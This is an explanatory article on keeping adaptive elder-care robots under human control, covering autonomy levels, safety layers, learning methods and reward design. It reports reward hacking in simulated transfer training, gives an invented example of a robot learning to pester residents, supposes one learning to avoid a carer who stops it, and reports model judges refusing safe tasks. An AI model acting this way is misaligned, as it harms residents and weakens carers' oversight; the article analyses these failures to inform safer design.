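# Human control over adaptive service robots in elder care

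## Adaptive care robots and what it means to control them

A service robot is a robot that does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, such as fetching, reminding, guiding or lifting. In elder care, they work in care homes and in older people's own homes. Much of the interest in them comes from a shortage of carers. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, 2024) cites an estimate that the United States will be short of 355,000 caregivers by 2040.

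Some care robots learn from the people they serve, so a robot that a care home accepted in January may behave differently in June even if nobody has changed its settings. Older care equipment, such as a hoist, does the same thing each time someone presses the same button. A learning robot requires control over both what it does now and how its behavior changes, often by different people using different tools.

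### Robots in care homes and private homes

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) sorts care robots by the kind of help they give. Socially assistive robots use conversation and encouragement to keep people company, lead exercises or prompt someone to take a tablet. Physically assistive robots, including robotic arms, smart wheelchairs and exoskeletons, help people to move, eat and wash. Remotely operated robots, such as a video screen on wheels, carry out commands from a clinician or carer elsewhere. Logistics robots deliver medicines or disinfect rooms and interact little with residents. The paper uses "service robot" only for this last group, but the term usually covers all four. Many buildings also have fixed or wearable sensors, which are not robots but can work alongside them.

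Actual products fall into more than one of these groups. Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre-tall robot in an Italian hospital, can fetch water for patients, show them the way to their treatment or act for a doctor who is somewhere else, according to Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026). Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026) reported that social robots that chat with residents and remind them about medication are now in regular use in some German care facilities. Shenzhen Nursing Home in southern China began using robots in 2019. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *How large is China’s companion robot market?*, describe a humanoid there that leads residents through tai chi and a wheeled robot that delivers supplies, folds clothes and tidies tabletops.

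The Shenzhen home's vice president told Li and colleagues that the robots had improved markedly, thanks to training in real-world settings. This is one manager's impression, reported in a state-run newspaper's article about a growing market. It is also unclear whether the robots learn in the home itself or the manufacturers collect data from many homes and send out better software. Learning in the home can change a robot's behaviour a little every day, while a software update changes it all at once, so a care home would need to watch for different things in each case.

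The conditions for using the same robot also differ between care homes and private homes. Care homes usually have staff on site who make scheduled rounds and know whom to call. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues add that care homes have some access to IT and maintenance teams, and to care staff who can reset a device after training. An older person living at home may go a long time between visits, and when the robot fails, they must rely on remote support, whoever is nearby, or themselves. Care homes are also subject to aged-care regulation, infection control and audits, while private households are subject mostly to consumer and privacy law.

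In care homes, walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands crowd the corridors, and staff rotate, so the nurse who knows how the robot normally behaves may be off duty when it does something odd. But in a private home, the only person within reach of the stop button may be the person the robot is helping.

An invented care home with 40 residents and one robot will serve as an example. Before each therapy session, the robot finds the resident, reminds them of the session, walks with them to the therapy room and hands them over to the therapist. It has no arms, so it cannot press lift buttons, but the home is all on one floor. Over time it learns when to remind each resident, how fast each one likes to walk and which corridors are clear at which hours. One resident, Mrs Hale, walks slowly and does not always wear her hearing aid.

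The home is imaginary, but researchers have worked on robots that escort residents to activities. Stegner and colleagues cite earlier work by Pollack and colleagues in which such a robot was supposed to learn each person's preferred walking speed. When 40 people share one robot, walking at Mrs Hale's pace makes the next resident wait longer.

### Adaptive and adaptable robots

An adaptive robot changes its own behaviour based on data it gathers in use, whereas an adaptable robot changes its behaviour only when a person changes its settings. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (2024) gives the example of an exercise robot, which is adaptable if the user picks the exercises and adaptive if the robot picks them.

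Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, make nearly the same distinction between what they call customisation and adaptation. The user initiates customisation by entering a choice directly, while the robot initiates adaptation. Customisation covers a fixed set of parameters, such as the robot's voice or how often it sends notifications, and their values stay the same until the user changes them.

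Adaptation in care robots includes more than learning. A robot that lowers its voice in a noisy room or turns to face whoever is speaking is adapting, but it need not store anything about anyone, and the next morning it behaves as it did before. A robot that keeps the information it gathers is harder to control. Suppose it slows down for Mrs Hale on a day when her hip is sore. An observer cannot tell whether it is responding to her pace at that moment or has recorded her as a slower walker. If it has recorded her that way, it may still move too slowly after her hip has healed.

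Adaptable robots are easier to oversee than adaptive ones because a person chose every change and could in principle be asked why. One reason to want an adaptive robot anyway is the work that customisation requires. Andriella and colleagues note that it takes effort and training, and that it disadvantages people who lack the expertise, time or confidence to adjust a system. Settings also go out of date, and in a home of 40 residents nobody is going to re-enter everyone's preferences every morning. Stegner and colleagues drew on two field studies in a senior living facility. They shadowed caregivers on shift in the first, and in the second had residents design and try out tasks for Stretch, a slim wheeled robot with one arm. Residents' preferences changed as they got used to the robot, and also with their mood or condition on the day. One resident's dexterity and mobility fluctuated significantly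 depending on whether they had recently taken their medication.

A robot can be both adaptive and adaptable. It might learn walking speeds by itself but let people set its voice volume in a menu. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues want any adaptation to come with clear controls to reset, pause or review it, which would give an adaptive robot some of the transparency of an adaptable one.

### Levels of autonomy

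A robot's level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, planning and acting in a task it does without a person. The standard account is by Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers, in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (2014). They divide a task into sensing the surroundings, planning what to do, and acting on the plan, and ask whether the person, the robot or both do each part. The answers place the robot on a scale of ten levels, from purely manual work to full autonomy. Here are six of the ten, applied to the walk to therapy.

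| Level | Who senses | Who plans | Who acts | On the walk to therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-operation | both | person | both | A person steers the robot down the corridor from a screen; the robot takes care of small movements |
| Batch processing | both | person | robot | A nurse enters the resident, the time and the route; the robot carries out the plan |
| Decision support | both | both | robot | The robot offers two routes and the nurse picks one |
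| Executive control | robot | both | robot | The nurse enters "bring Mrs Hale to therapy" and the robot works out the rest |
| Supervisory control | both | robot | robot | The robot does the whole job while a nurse watches and can step in |
| Full autonomy | robot | robot | robot | The robot works through the day's sessions with nobody watching |

The levels apply to a robot doing a particular task, so one robot can operate at several levels in the same morning. The hypothetical robot might look for Mrs Hale without help, then need the therapist's confirmation before it leaves her.

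Two arrangements from the middle of the autonomy range matter a great deal in care. In ask-first mode, the robot proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. In act-unless-stopped mode, it announces an action and carries it out unless a person objects. Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues (2025) call these the "human-oriented" and "robot-oriented" semiautonomous levels in *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*. They write that ask-first mode usually keeps the user aware of what the robot is doing and in control of it, but requires more communication. Act-unless-stopped mode requires less, but the robot may take over decisions that belong to the user.

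The modes differ most when nobody answers. Suppose the robot knocks at Mrs Hale's door and she doesn't hear it because her hearing aid is on the bedside table. In ask-first mode, it waits outside and she may miss her session. In act-unless-stopped mode, it announces itself, detects no objection and enters her bedroom. This is an ordinary problem. One participant in the work of Stegner and colleagues sometimes went without their hearing aids or found that the batteries had run out. Residents in that work also disagreed about how the robot should enter. Some wanted it to knock and enter, some wanted it to knock, make an announcement and enter, and others wanted it to knock and wait for a reply.

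### Three things to control

A buyer can learn from a robot's level of autonomy who does what during a task, but not who decided the task was worth doing or whether the robot will do it the same way next month.

In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 research articles that mention autonomy. In 238 of them the word was only a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those autonomy meant how little a human operator intervenes while the robot is running. Kim and colleagues object that this treats autonomy as a single dimension, as they say the scale of Beer, Fisk and Rogers does. They also reject the assumption that more human involvement must mean less robot autonomy, so that 90% for the human leaves 10% for the robot. A swarm of drones can require a lot of work from its operator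 while also showing a lot of goal-directed behaviour.

Their taxonomy separates human involvement while the robot is running from involvement beforehand, when people specify its behaviour in more or less detail. They classify robots that adapt to people as having behaviour that is largely unspecified beforehand. This is true but incomplete for anyone who has to run such a robot, because people can still govern its learning after it arrives.

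Controlling an adaptive care robot means controlling three things. The first is what the robot does now: whether it sets off, turns, waits or stops. The second is what it may learn, including whose behaviour it learns from, which of its own behaviours can change, and whether anyone can undo the change. The third is the goals and limits people give it, such as getting residents to therapy on time or never entering a bathroom.

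A person can hold any one of these without the others. The familiar case is control over a robot's goals but not its actions. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, classes a robot as fully autonomous even when people gave it high-level goals such as fetching food or cleaning, because the robot handled every action itself. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* makes the same distinction between self-sufficiency, the capability to perform a task without outside help, and self-directedness, the capability to choose one's own goals. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is highly self-sufficient but hardly self-directed.

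A person can also control a robot's actions without controlling what it learns, a case that is less familiar and easier to miss. For example, a care worker might press stop whenever the robot hurries a resident. If it stops every time, she has effective control over its present behaviour. But if the robot learns from interruptions, each press is also training data, and she has no say in what the robot learns from it. It might learn to walk more slowly, but a badly designed robot might instead learn to prefer corridors where she is absent.

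Conversely, the manager of the home can switch off learning from her office, freezing the robot's behaviour as it is, and still be unable to stop it from clipping a walking frame at the other end of the building. A manufacturer can cap the robot's speed so that nothing it learns will ever break the cap, but the robot can still learn to rush one resident and move very slowly with another while staying below it.

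### Who can reach what

Six parties have some hold on a care robot, and their reach is uneven.

The resident can control what the robot does in the moment by accepting or refusing a reminder, calling the robot or sending it away. Residents also supply much of the data the robot learns from, often without being able to see what it has learned. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues observe that these systems are meant to benefit older people, but older people are not always the main users of the interfaces, and in care facilities many functions go through staff.

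Care staff can start, redirect or stop a task, and they can correct what the robot has learned about a resident if its tools allow it. The caregivers whom Stegner and colleagues shadowed knew a great deal about individual residents' needs, and a robot would have to get this knowledge from them. The robot also has to fit into the existing hierarchy between caregivers and residents.

How much control family members have depends on where the robot is used. In a care home, they may receive status reports and ask for changes, while in a private home they often set up and troubleshoot the robot, so they control its settings.

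The deployer is the organisation that uses the robot, here the company that runs the care home. It chooses the robot's tasks and decides which rooms the robot may enter and, if the product allows it, whether the robot learns at all. A remote operator, if there is one, can drive the robot or take over when it gets stuck, but normally has no influence over what it learns or what it is for. Who should prevail when these people disagree is a separate dispute.

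The designer or manufacturer is rarely present where the robot works, but it has the most far-reaching control. It determines what the robot can learn, which goals it starts with, which limits no customer can lift, and what the stop button does. If it keeps the right to update the software remotely, it can change any of these overnight, and the staff on the morning shift may have no way of knowing.

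## Tracing the robot's behaviour to its architecture and learning method

One morning the robot sets off for the therapy room and leaves Mrs Hale ten metres behind. The care home wants to know why, and whether it will happen again. How easily anyone can find out depends on how the manufacturer chose to divide up the robot's software and how it chose to have each part learn.

### Software in layers

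Many robots use separate software for perception, task planning and movement. Perception software turns camera images and other sensor readings into estimates, such as where the walls are and how far away Mrs Hale is. Planning software selects the steps: go to her room, remind her, walk with her, hand her over. Movement software turns each step into motor commands, many times a second. Careful designers add a safety layer that monitors the other layers and can block their commands.

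A planner can take a second to process a request, but the controller beneath it must process motor readings continuously. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a technical overview, these functions are kept separate because of such differences in computational and physical requirements.

*Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a real design similar to the imaginary robot. In this design, the robot escorts older people around an indoor care facility, and its software has five components. One finds the person in the camera image and estimates their position, and another steers the robot to stay with them. The other three locate the robot on its map, plan its routes, and handle conversation and safety monitoring.

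If that robot left someone behind, an engineer could read the messages between its components. The camera software may have lost track of the person behind a linen trolley, so that the steering software responded correctly to wrong information. Or the camera software may have reported the right distance and the steering software failed to slow down. These faults need different repairs, and the engineer can often replace one component without changing what the others have learned.

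Tracing the robot's behaviour this way is possible only if the manufacturer records the messages and lets the customer read them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues want logs and settings to fit care workers' existing roles and paperwork, so that staff can understand and adjust the robot without a specialist. They also want core functions to keep running when the network fails, and the robot to show clearly which services are down. The escort robot uses OpenAI's GPT-4o online for speech, so if the connection dropped, it could presumably still walk with someone but not recognise a spoken request to wait.

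### What a safety layer can veto

When a nurse taps "cancel" on a tablet, the tablet sends a request to the planning software. If that software has frozen, the robot keeps going. *Physical AI* therefore distinguishes cancelling a task from an emergency stop, which needs its own path to the motors, for instance through separate electronics. The overview also describes permission to move that expires unless the software keeps renewing it. The renewals must stop when the software that monitors the task stalls, even if another part of the program still signals that all is well. A buyer can test this by asking the manufacturer to freeze the planning software during a demonstration and then pressing stop.

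Human control also requires deciding what happens after a stop. *RoboAssist* (2026) describes a humanoid that hands instruments to surgeons and has two kinds of protection. When the surgeon comes too close during a handover, the robot changes its movement and resumes once the situation is safe. A separate supervisor monitors the robot's body, and its stop stays on until someone outside the system releases it. In a care home, a service robot can reasonably resume by itself after waiting for a resident to cross the corridor, but not after a balance fault.

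Stopping the robot can also be dangerous. A therapist interviewed for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) wanted residents to be able to lean on a robot that walks them to therapy. If such a robot brakes hard, the person leaning on it may fall. Engineers can instead use runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control from the sophisticated controller to a simpler one that they have already verified. Here the simpler controller might slow the robot gradually and then hold it still.

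A robot cannot detect through force limits and distance sensors that a resident is asleep and should not be woken. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an example in which a caregiver tells a robot to check on the residents of three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model writes the plan. One set of checks compares the plan with the caregiver's intent and the home's policies before the robot moves. A second compares it with the current state of the building before and during the task, and a third enforces physical safety throughout. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement in which every command must pass through two gates before reaching the motors. One gate screens plans and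 the other limits motor commands.

The checks on plans often rely on a trained model too, which can both miss hazards and refuse safe tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) tested models as judges that allow or refuse a robot's next action. Given both the camera image and a description of the task, a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, caught 87% of the hazards and refused 15% of the safe tasks. A larger model from the same family caught 83% and refused 14%. It also let a robot throw away valuables because it judged the action harmless. If a judge with the smaller model's error rate checked one safe trip a day for each of 40 residents, it would refuse about six trips a day, and staff would soon want to switch it off. Newer models may well judge better, but a manufacturer should be able to supply both rates for its own product.

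The escort robot's safety monitor is also a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. It watches for falls and can interrupt whatever the robot is doing. The safety system includes a written instruction telling the robot's language model to raise the alarm at once if the monitor detects a fall. Language models usually follow such instructions, but they aren't guaranteed to. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026), a review of recent research, found that such instructions are a common safety mechanism. Few of the studies it covered systematically reported how their robots failed or how a caregiver should step in when the system was uncertain.

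### One model from camera to motors

In an end-to-end design, the opposite of a layered one, a single trained model turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands. When the instruction is in ordinary language, engineers call the model a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

A single model is appealing because a layered system loses information between layers. If the tracker outputs only Mrs Hale's position, no later planner can tell that she is wincing. A single model can in principle learn to slow down when someone winces, even if no one anticipated that case.

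But an inspector can see only the model's inputs and outputs. Between them are millions or billions of numbers, and no single one represents the distance to Mrs Hale. To find out why the robot left her behind, an engineer has to rerun the scene without the linen trolley, or in better light, and see whether the behaviour changes. That can show which circumstances trigger the fault, but not where in the model to repair it.

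If a vision-language-action (VLA) model doesn't write a plan before it acts, people can't screen the plan and can block the model only by withholding an instruction or limiting its movement commands. Someone who wants to keep the robot out of bedrooms during rest periods must either make the model produce a readable plan first or physically restrict where the robot can go, as a locked door would.

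Developers can mix the two designs. In *RoboAssist*, a VLA produces the handover movement, while separate software slows the robot near the surgeon and can override the VLA. *Modular Safety Guardrails* argues for keeping such protection outside the model, where other people can audit it and engineers can update it without retraining everything else. Individual layers in a layered design can still be hard to understand, because a learned component can be as opaque as a small end-to-end model. A buyer therefore has to ask how each component learned its behaviour.

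### Reinforcement learning in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward based on the results. It gradually changes its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, to collect more reward. Mistakes made while learning would be intolerable with a real person in the robot's arms, so developers usually have the program practise in a simulation. They decide what the simulation contains, what earns reward and which limits apply. The computer generates all the training data, so none of it comes from residents.

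*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri et al., 2026) describes training AIREC, a Japanese humanoid intended for physical caregiving, to make bed-to-wheelchair transfers. Training took place entirely in simulation, with 2,048 copies of the bedroom running at once on a single graphics card, and the policy reached competitive performance in about an hour. The paper reports that this led to the first such transfer of a medical mannequin by a humanoid without human intervention.

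The researchers' main difficulty was specifying what they wanted the robot to do. When they rewarded it mostly for moving the body closer to the wheelchair, it did so in ways nobody would accept. Only one of five training runs succeeded on a longer transfer with an obstacle in the way. Among the four failures, the robot carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles in one run, launched them into the air in two and flipped them through 360 degrees in another.

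Miller and colleagues made three changes. They rewarded the robot for bringing its arms, chest and hands close to matching points on the person's body. They rewarded transport only while the hands and forearms stayed close. They also gave a rough path for the body to follow, which the robot could later abandon if it found a better one. These hints made up only about 5 to 10% of the total reward, but with them the robot carried the person in much the same way in every run.

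Another loophole was subtler. The researchers first paid a reward at every moment for how precisely the person was sitting in the chair, so the robot rushed there to collect for longer and placed the person less precisely. They then paid only for improvement since the previous moment. If u is the precision score, the payments over T moments add up to

(u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + … + (u_T − u_{T−1}) = u_T − u₀.

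Everything in the middle cancels, so only the start and the finish count, and rushing earns nothing extra.

The robot also learned bad habits from errors in the simulation. The simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor, so the robot learned to push hard against it while lowering the person, which would have tipped over a real wheelchair. The researchers made the simulated chair slightly bulkier than the real one so that the robot learned to keep clear of it.

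The trials on the physical robot used a plastic training mannequin 155 cm tall and weighing 15 kg, with its wrists and knees loosely tied together. AIREC replayed movements recorded in simulation, at a third of the original speed, and did not react to the mannequin. In simulation, the policy had coped with bodies of 11 to 33 kg and with sudden pushes, and had learned to hold on more tightly when pushed, but the physical trials did not test any of this. Replaying the same movement did not always give the same outcome, and some attempts failed.

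AIREC also halts when the turning force required of a joint, or the error in the joint's position, exceeds its rated limit. It often did so while lowering the mannequin into the chair, and Miller and colleagues could not fix the problem. A halt at that point could leave a living person hanging above the seat. The robot can carry up to about 35 kg. Holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would take about 375 newton-metres of turning force at each shoulder, and the present motors are rated for 220. Stronger motors exist, so the researchers consider safety the more fundamental barrier, as a typical neural-network policy comes with no guarantee that it will avoid dangerous movements when the situation changes slightly. The researchers also want touch sensors over the robot's whole body before it handles people. Japanese humanoids built between 2006 and 2015 did transfer real people, but a caregiver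 had to do parts of the job, such as lifting the legs.

This kind of learning can end before delivery, which is convenient for a care home. If the manufacturer then leaves the policy unchanged, the robot applies the same rule in June as in January. The home can report a fault, but only the manufacturer can repair it, by reproducing it in simulation, correcting the reward or the simulated room, and then training and testing again. In the meantime, the manufacturer can roll the robot back to an earlier, known version of its policy.

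### Learning from demonstration

A care worker can also show the robot what to do, and the robot generalises from the examples. To teach a robot arm, people usually take hold of it and move it through the task while it records the motion. The designer decides what the robot records and how it generalises, and the demonstrator supplies the data.

Much of this work uses movement primitives, which are short reusable movements in a mathematical form that adjusts to new starting points and goals. In a simple version, a dynamic movement primitive sets the acceleration of the robot's hand as

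acceleration = α(β(goal − position) − velocity) + f.

The first part of a dynamic movement primitive behaves like a damped spring that pulls the hand towards the goal. The designer chooses its constants, α and β. The second part, f, is an extra push that the software fits to the demonstration to shape the path. Since f fades towards the end, the hand still arrives if somebody moves the goal. A probabilistic movement primitive works from several demonstrations and stores their average path and how much they varied around it.

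The teacher has to tell the robot what the goal is relative to. In the experiment in *Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026), a participant could teach the arm to stop five inches above a particular bucket, and it would then follow the bucket wherever it was moved. If the goal wasn't tied to an object, the arm would return to the original spot in the air. The home's robot has no arms, but a care worker could still teach it a position by pushing it to where Mrs Hale likes it to wait, just beside her armchair. If the care worker teaches that position relative to the room and the cleaners later move the chair, the robot will still wait in the old spot.

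Moorman and colleagues had 48 volunteers teach a robot arm to set a table and mix potting soil, with one demonstration per skill. Some volunteers could only watch the real arm replay what it had learned, and their robots completed 19% of the tasks' steps on average. Others also got advice from a language model on how to break the task into skills, and a headset that showed an animated robot performing the learned movement in the room. Their robots completed 56%. With either aid alone, robots completed about 32%. Volunteers with both aids also predicted more accurately what their robot could do, although they spent longer teaching it.

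These volunteers were 26 on average, and even the best-supported group produced robots that missed 44% of the steps. Older people may find teaching a robot harder. *Developing Design Guidelines for Older Adults with Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Hedlund-Botti, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) compared older and younger adults as teachers. The older group found the process less usable and was more critical of the robot's performance.

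*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for another Georgia Tech study, which should come closer to real care. People who look after older adults will teach a pair of robot arms in a house that the university uses for research. They will include nurses, doctors, therapists, relatives and neighbours, all without robotics experience, and no expert will coach them live. Participants will practise with instructional videos on the first visit, teach set tasks with automated feedback on the second and invent their own tasks on the third. A comparison group will skip the first visit. The researchers will measure how much of each task the robots complete, how far participants misjudge their robots, and how much trust and effort the teaching involves.

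The paper presents a plan without results, so it cannot yet show whether care staff teach better than young volunteers. Moorman and colleagues chose probabilistic movement primitives because they train quickly on few examples and still work when objects are moved, whereas VLAs may need time-consuming extra training to match one person's preferences.

Teachers also have trouble seeing what a robot has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a robot indicate during teaching what it would do next. In one of their two studies, it did so by looking towards its intended target. The feedback could improve both the teaching and the teachers' understanding of the robot's capabilities.

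When a taught skill fails, the demonstration may have included a detail that the teacher did not mean to teach. Robohub's *A faster way to teach a robot* describes a system that works out which features of the scene would have to change for the robot to succeed. It then asks the user which of these features do not matter, such as the colour of a mug, and generates extra training examples in which those features vary. If each skill is learned from only one demonstration, an even simpler remedy is to delete the demonstration and teach the skill again.

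Some skills cannot be demonstrated to a robot at all. Miller and colleagues also had an expert try to lift the mannequin by remote control, but it slipped through the robot's arms faster than the expert could react.

### Learning preferences from daily use

A robot can also keep learning from how people respond to it. Some systems ask for feedback directly. *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2022) describes a method in which a person watches the robot practise and presses a green button for good behaviour and a red one for bad. Other systems infer approval from residents' ordinary actions, such as getting up when the robot reminds them. The designer sets the options the robot may try and the events that count as success. Residents and staff then supply the feedback it learns from, often without realising it.

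People who knowingly give their opinion of a robot can still disagree about it. In the study that followed from the 2022 plan, care partners rated the robot's handling of medicines as less successful than the general public did, according to the researchers' slides for *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*. A robot trained on care partners' ratings might therefore learn something different from one trained on the general public's.

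The definition of success can matter even more than who supplies the data. Suppose the home's robot can choose among three styles of reminder. The figures in this example are invented.

| Reminder style | Residents who go to therapy | Residents annoyed | Reward for attendance alone | Reward minus 0.5 per annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet reminder | 50% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| A reminder and one follow-up | 60% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
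| Repeated reminders until the resident gets up | 80% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A robot that earns one point for each attended session will learn to pester people. If the designer also subtracts half a point for each annoyed resident, the robot will instead learn the second style, which scores 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55, more than either alternative. The learning algorithm is the same in both cases.

The penalty of 0.5 means that one attended session is worth two annoyed residents, which is a judgement about care, not engineering. If the penalty were below 0.4, the third style would again be best. Between 0.4 and 2 the second is best, and above 2 the robot would give only one quiet reminder. A therapist and a resident might well choose different numbers, and a home that has never seen the penalty cannot know whose view it reflects.

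The robot will also miss some of the annoyance it causes. Suppose it detects only half, because many residents are too polite to complain. Pestering then appears to annoy 30% of residents and scores 0.65, while the second style scores 0.575. The robot therefore learns to pester, even though the designer chose a sensible penalty.

Learning individual preferences also takes a long time. If one reminder style succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%, a conventional statistical test needs about 390 reminders in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If Mrs Hale has one session every weekday, that comparison would take three years. With data from all 40 residents, it would take about a month, but it would compare the styles for the average resident rather than for her. Practical systems have to compromise, for example by starting from the average and adjusting slowly for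 each person.

The robot can also draw false conclusions from small amounts of data. If Mrs Hale misses several quiet reminders because her hearing aid is on the bedside table, the robot may learn that she needs more insistent ones. A care worker could spot this mistake if the robot showed its current estimate and the days it was based on. The care worker could then delete those days and have the robot recalculate, but only if the robot keeps a record of each reminder and its outcome. If it stores only a running score, the care worker can reset the score but cannot remove the effect of one bad week. The home can also limit in advance what such learning may change.

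### Large pretrained models

Before they reach the care home, large language models and VLAs are trained on enormous collections of text and images, and VLAs also on recordings of robots at work. The developer chooses this data and the training method. Most of the people who produced the data have no connection to the home, and any data the home adds is tiny by comparison.

Information from the home can reach the model in two ways, and staff have much more control over the first. The robot may keep written notes, such as "Mrs Hale likes to stop at the window", and include them in what the model reads before each walk. Staff can read, correct and delete these notes. The supplier may instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data from the home. This spreads the information across the model's internal numbers, where nobody can locate it, and training on one habit can disrupt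 others that used to work.

As with any end-to-end design, finding an error requires testing the model on many variations of the situation. The supplier can then change the written instructions, fine-tune the model again, block the behaviour with a separate safety layer, or go back to an earlier version. Changing the instructions or fine-tuning the model requires a new round of tests, including tests of behaviour that nobody meant to change. The supplier can rarely undo the error by deleting the training example responsible, because usually no one can tell which example that was.

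A care home can return a robot to its earlier behaviour only if someone has kept the old version of its model. When the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may replace or retire it, and the home may be unable to restore the old version. A buyer can ask for a fixed version, notice before any change, and a period during which the old version remains available.

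## Choosing how much the robot does alone

A care home that understands where its robot's behaviour comes from still has to decide how much the robot should do alone. The single setting that suppliers may offer for the whole machine, such as "assisted" or "autonomous", is too coarse, because even on one trip to therapy a mistake in the corridor matters much less than one in Mrs Hale's bedroom.

### Setting the level task by task

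How much the robot does alone should depend mainly on how much harm a mistake could cause and whether anyone could undo it. If the robot takes a resident down the longer corridor, she arrives two minutes late and the robot can choose a better route the next day. If it enters her room while she is dressing, it invades her privacy, and correcting its behavior later won't undo that.

How much a robot does alone should depend more on the harm a mistake could cause than on the difficulty of the task. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of organising medicine bottles, which is simple but dangerous to get wrong. It also cites an experiment in which caregivers driving a mobile telepresence robot preferred more robot autonomy on simple tasks and less on complex ones. A home that followed that preference alone might let a robot organise medicine bottles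 by itself because the task is simple.

For small, reversible mistakes, a rough calculation will do. Asking a person first is worthwhile when

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes the person would catch × cost of a mistake > cost of asking.

Suppose the robot picks a blocked corridor on one trip in 20, losing two minutes each time, and a nurse would always catch the mistake if asked. Asking her saves an average of six seconds per trip but takes 15 seconds of her time, so the robot should choose by itself. Now suppose it also misjudges one bedroom entry in 20, and the staff would give up half an hour of work to prevent one such intrusion. Even if the nurse catches only half of these mistakes, asking saves the equivalent of 45 seconds per entry, three times as long as asking takes. All these figures are invented, and the half hour is a moral judgement expressed as a number. Where a mistake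 could cause a fall or a wrong dose, no such number is credible, and the home should require a person to confirm the action.

The resident's abilities determine which arrangements can work. Ask-first mode requires a resident who can hear, understand and answer a question. Act-unless-stopped mode requires one who can object in time, which is harder. A resident who speaks slowly after a stroke may manage to say yes to a question but not to say "stop" before the robot sets off. When a resident cannot answer at all, the robot can ask a care worker instead of acting alone. Abilities also change within a day. Stegner and colleagues describe a resident whose dexterity depended on recent medication, and who might therefore need one setting before a dose and another after it.

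Some tasks are worth doing for their own sake. A woman who has laid her own table for sixty years may want a robot only to carry the plates. Gutman (2021) warns in *Levels of automation in a robot assistant for elder care* that a robot that takes over too much can leave older people bored, inactive and out of practice.

For the imaginary home, these considerations might lead to the following starting levels.

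| Step | What could go wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding Mrs Hale | It interrupts a phone call | Mostly | The robot acts alone |
| Entering her bedroom | It walks in while she is undressed | No | Ask-first; if nobody answers, it calls a care worker |
| Choosing a corridor | She walks further than necessary | Yes | The robot acts alone |
| Walking with her | She hurries to keep up and falls | No | She sets the pace, and the robot stops when she stops |
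| Leaving her at therapy | She is left standing alone | Not if she falls | Ask-first; the therapist confirms |

Another resident might have a different table. Someone who is steady on his feet and hates being followed may want only the reminder.

### What the activity is for

In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) argue that the choice should start from the point of the activity. They call an activity goal-directed if its main point is a result outside the activity, as with surgery or driving somewhere, and practice-oriented if the point is largely in doing it, as with reading a novel or having drinks with friends. A machine that achieves the result can remove most of the value of a practice-oriented activity, while taking little away from a goal-directed one.

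Most care serves both kinds of purpose, so how much a robot should do alone depends largely on whether the two can be separated. The paper gives urine collection in children's cancer care as an example where they can. Nurses need the sample to test for chemotherapy toxins, which can pass through the skin, and they often have no time to put on protective clothing. A nurse can be attentive to the child without handling the urine, so a robot may take over that part.

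The paper describes a hypothetical "wee-bot" that would do this. It drives to the patient's room and waits for the nurse to confirm that they are present. Then it collects the sample from the toilet and returns to the nurse, who either sends it to the laboratory or has the robot analyze it. The nurse remains responsible throughout.

Lifting someone from a bed into a wheelchair is harder to divide up. The carer also makes eye contact, checks the person's physical and neurological state, and builds the trust that later makes the patient honest about symptoms. But some people see being lifted as just transport and would rather have a machine do it. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both views legitimate, so they prefer to leave the decision to the older person.

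They caution that a nursing home cannot grant every preference, because many people work there under shared rules and procedures. They also make it a condition that residents can refuse the robot in practice. This needs deliberate protection, because a home that has paid for robots will be under economic pressure to use them on everyone.

This way of thinking works well for the walk to therapy. On a task list, the job would be "take resident to therapy", which a robot can do. But a nurse who walks with Mrs Hale might also notice a new limp or hear that she slept badly. A nurse could ask how she slept at her door before the robot sets off. To notice a limp, someone would have to see her walk, either by watching her arrive or by taking the robot's place once a week.

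The nature of the activity doesn't settle what may be delegated, though. In the lifting example, that depends mostly on the resident's preference. The nature of the activity also doesn't determine how likely the robot is to fail. A resident who regards lifting as transport has no objection in principle to a robot doing it, but the humanoid that Miller and colleagues tested often halted while lowering a mannequin into a chair. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe intend their approach to be used alongside considerations such as health benefits and cost, and it isn't sufficient on its own.

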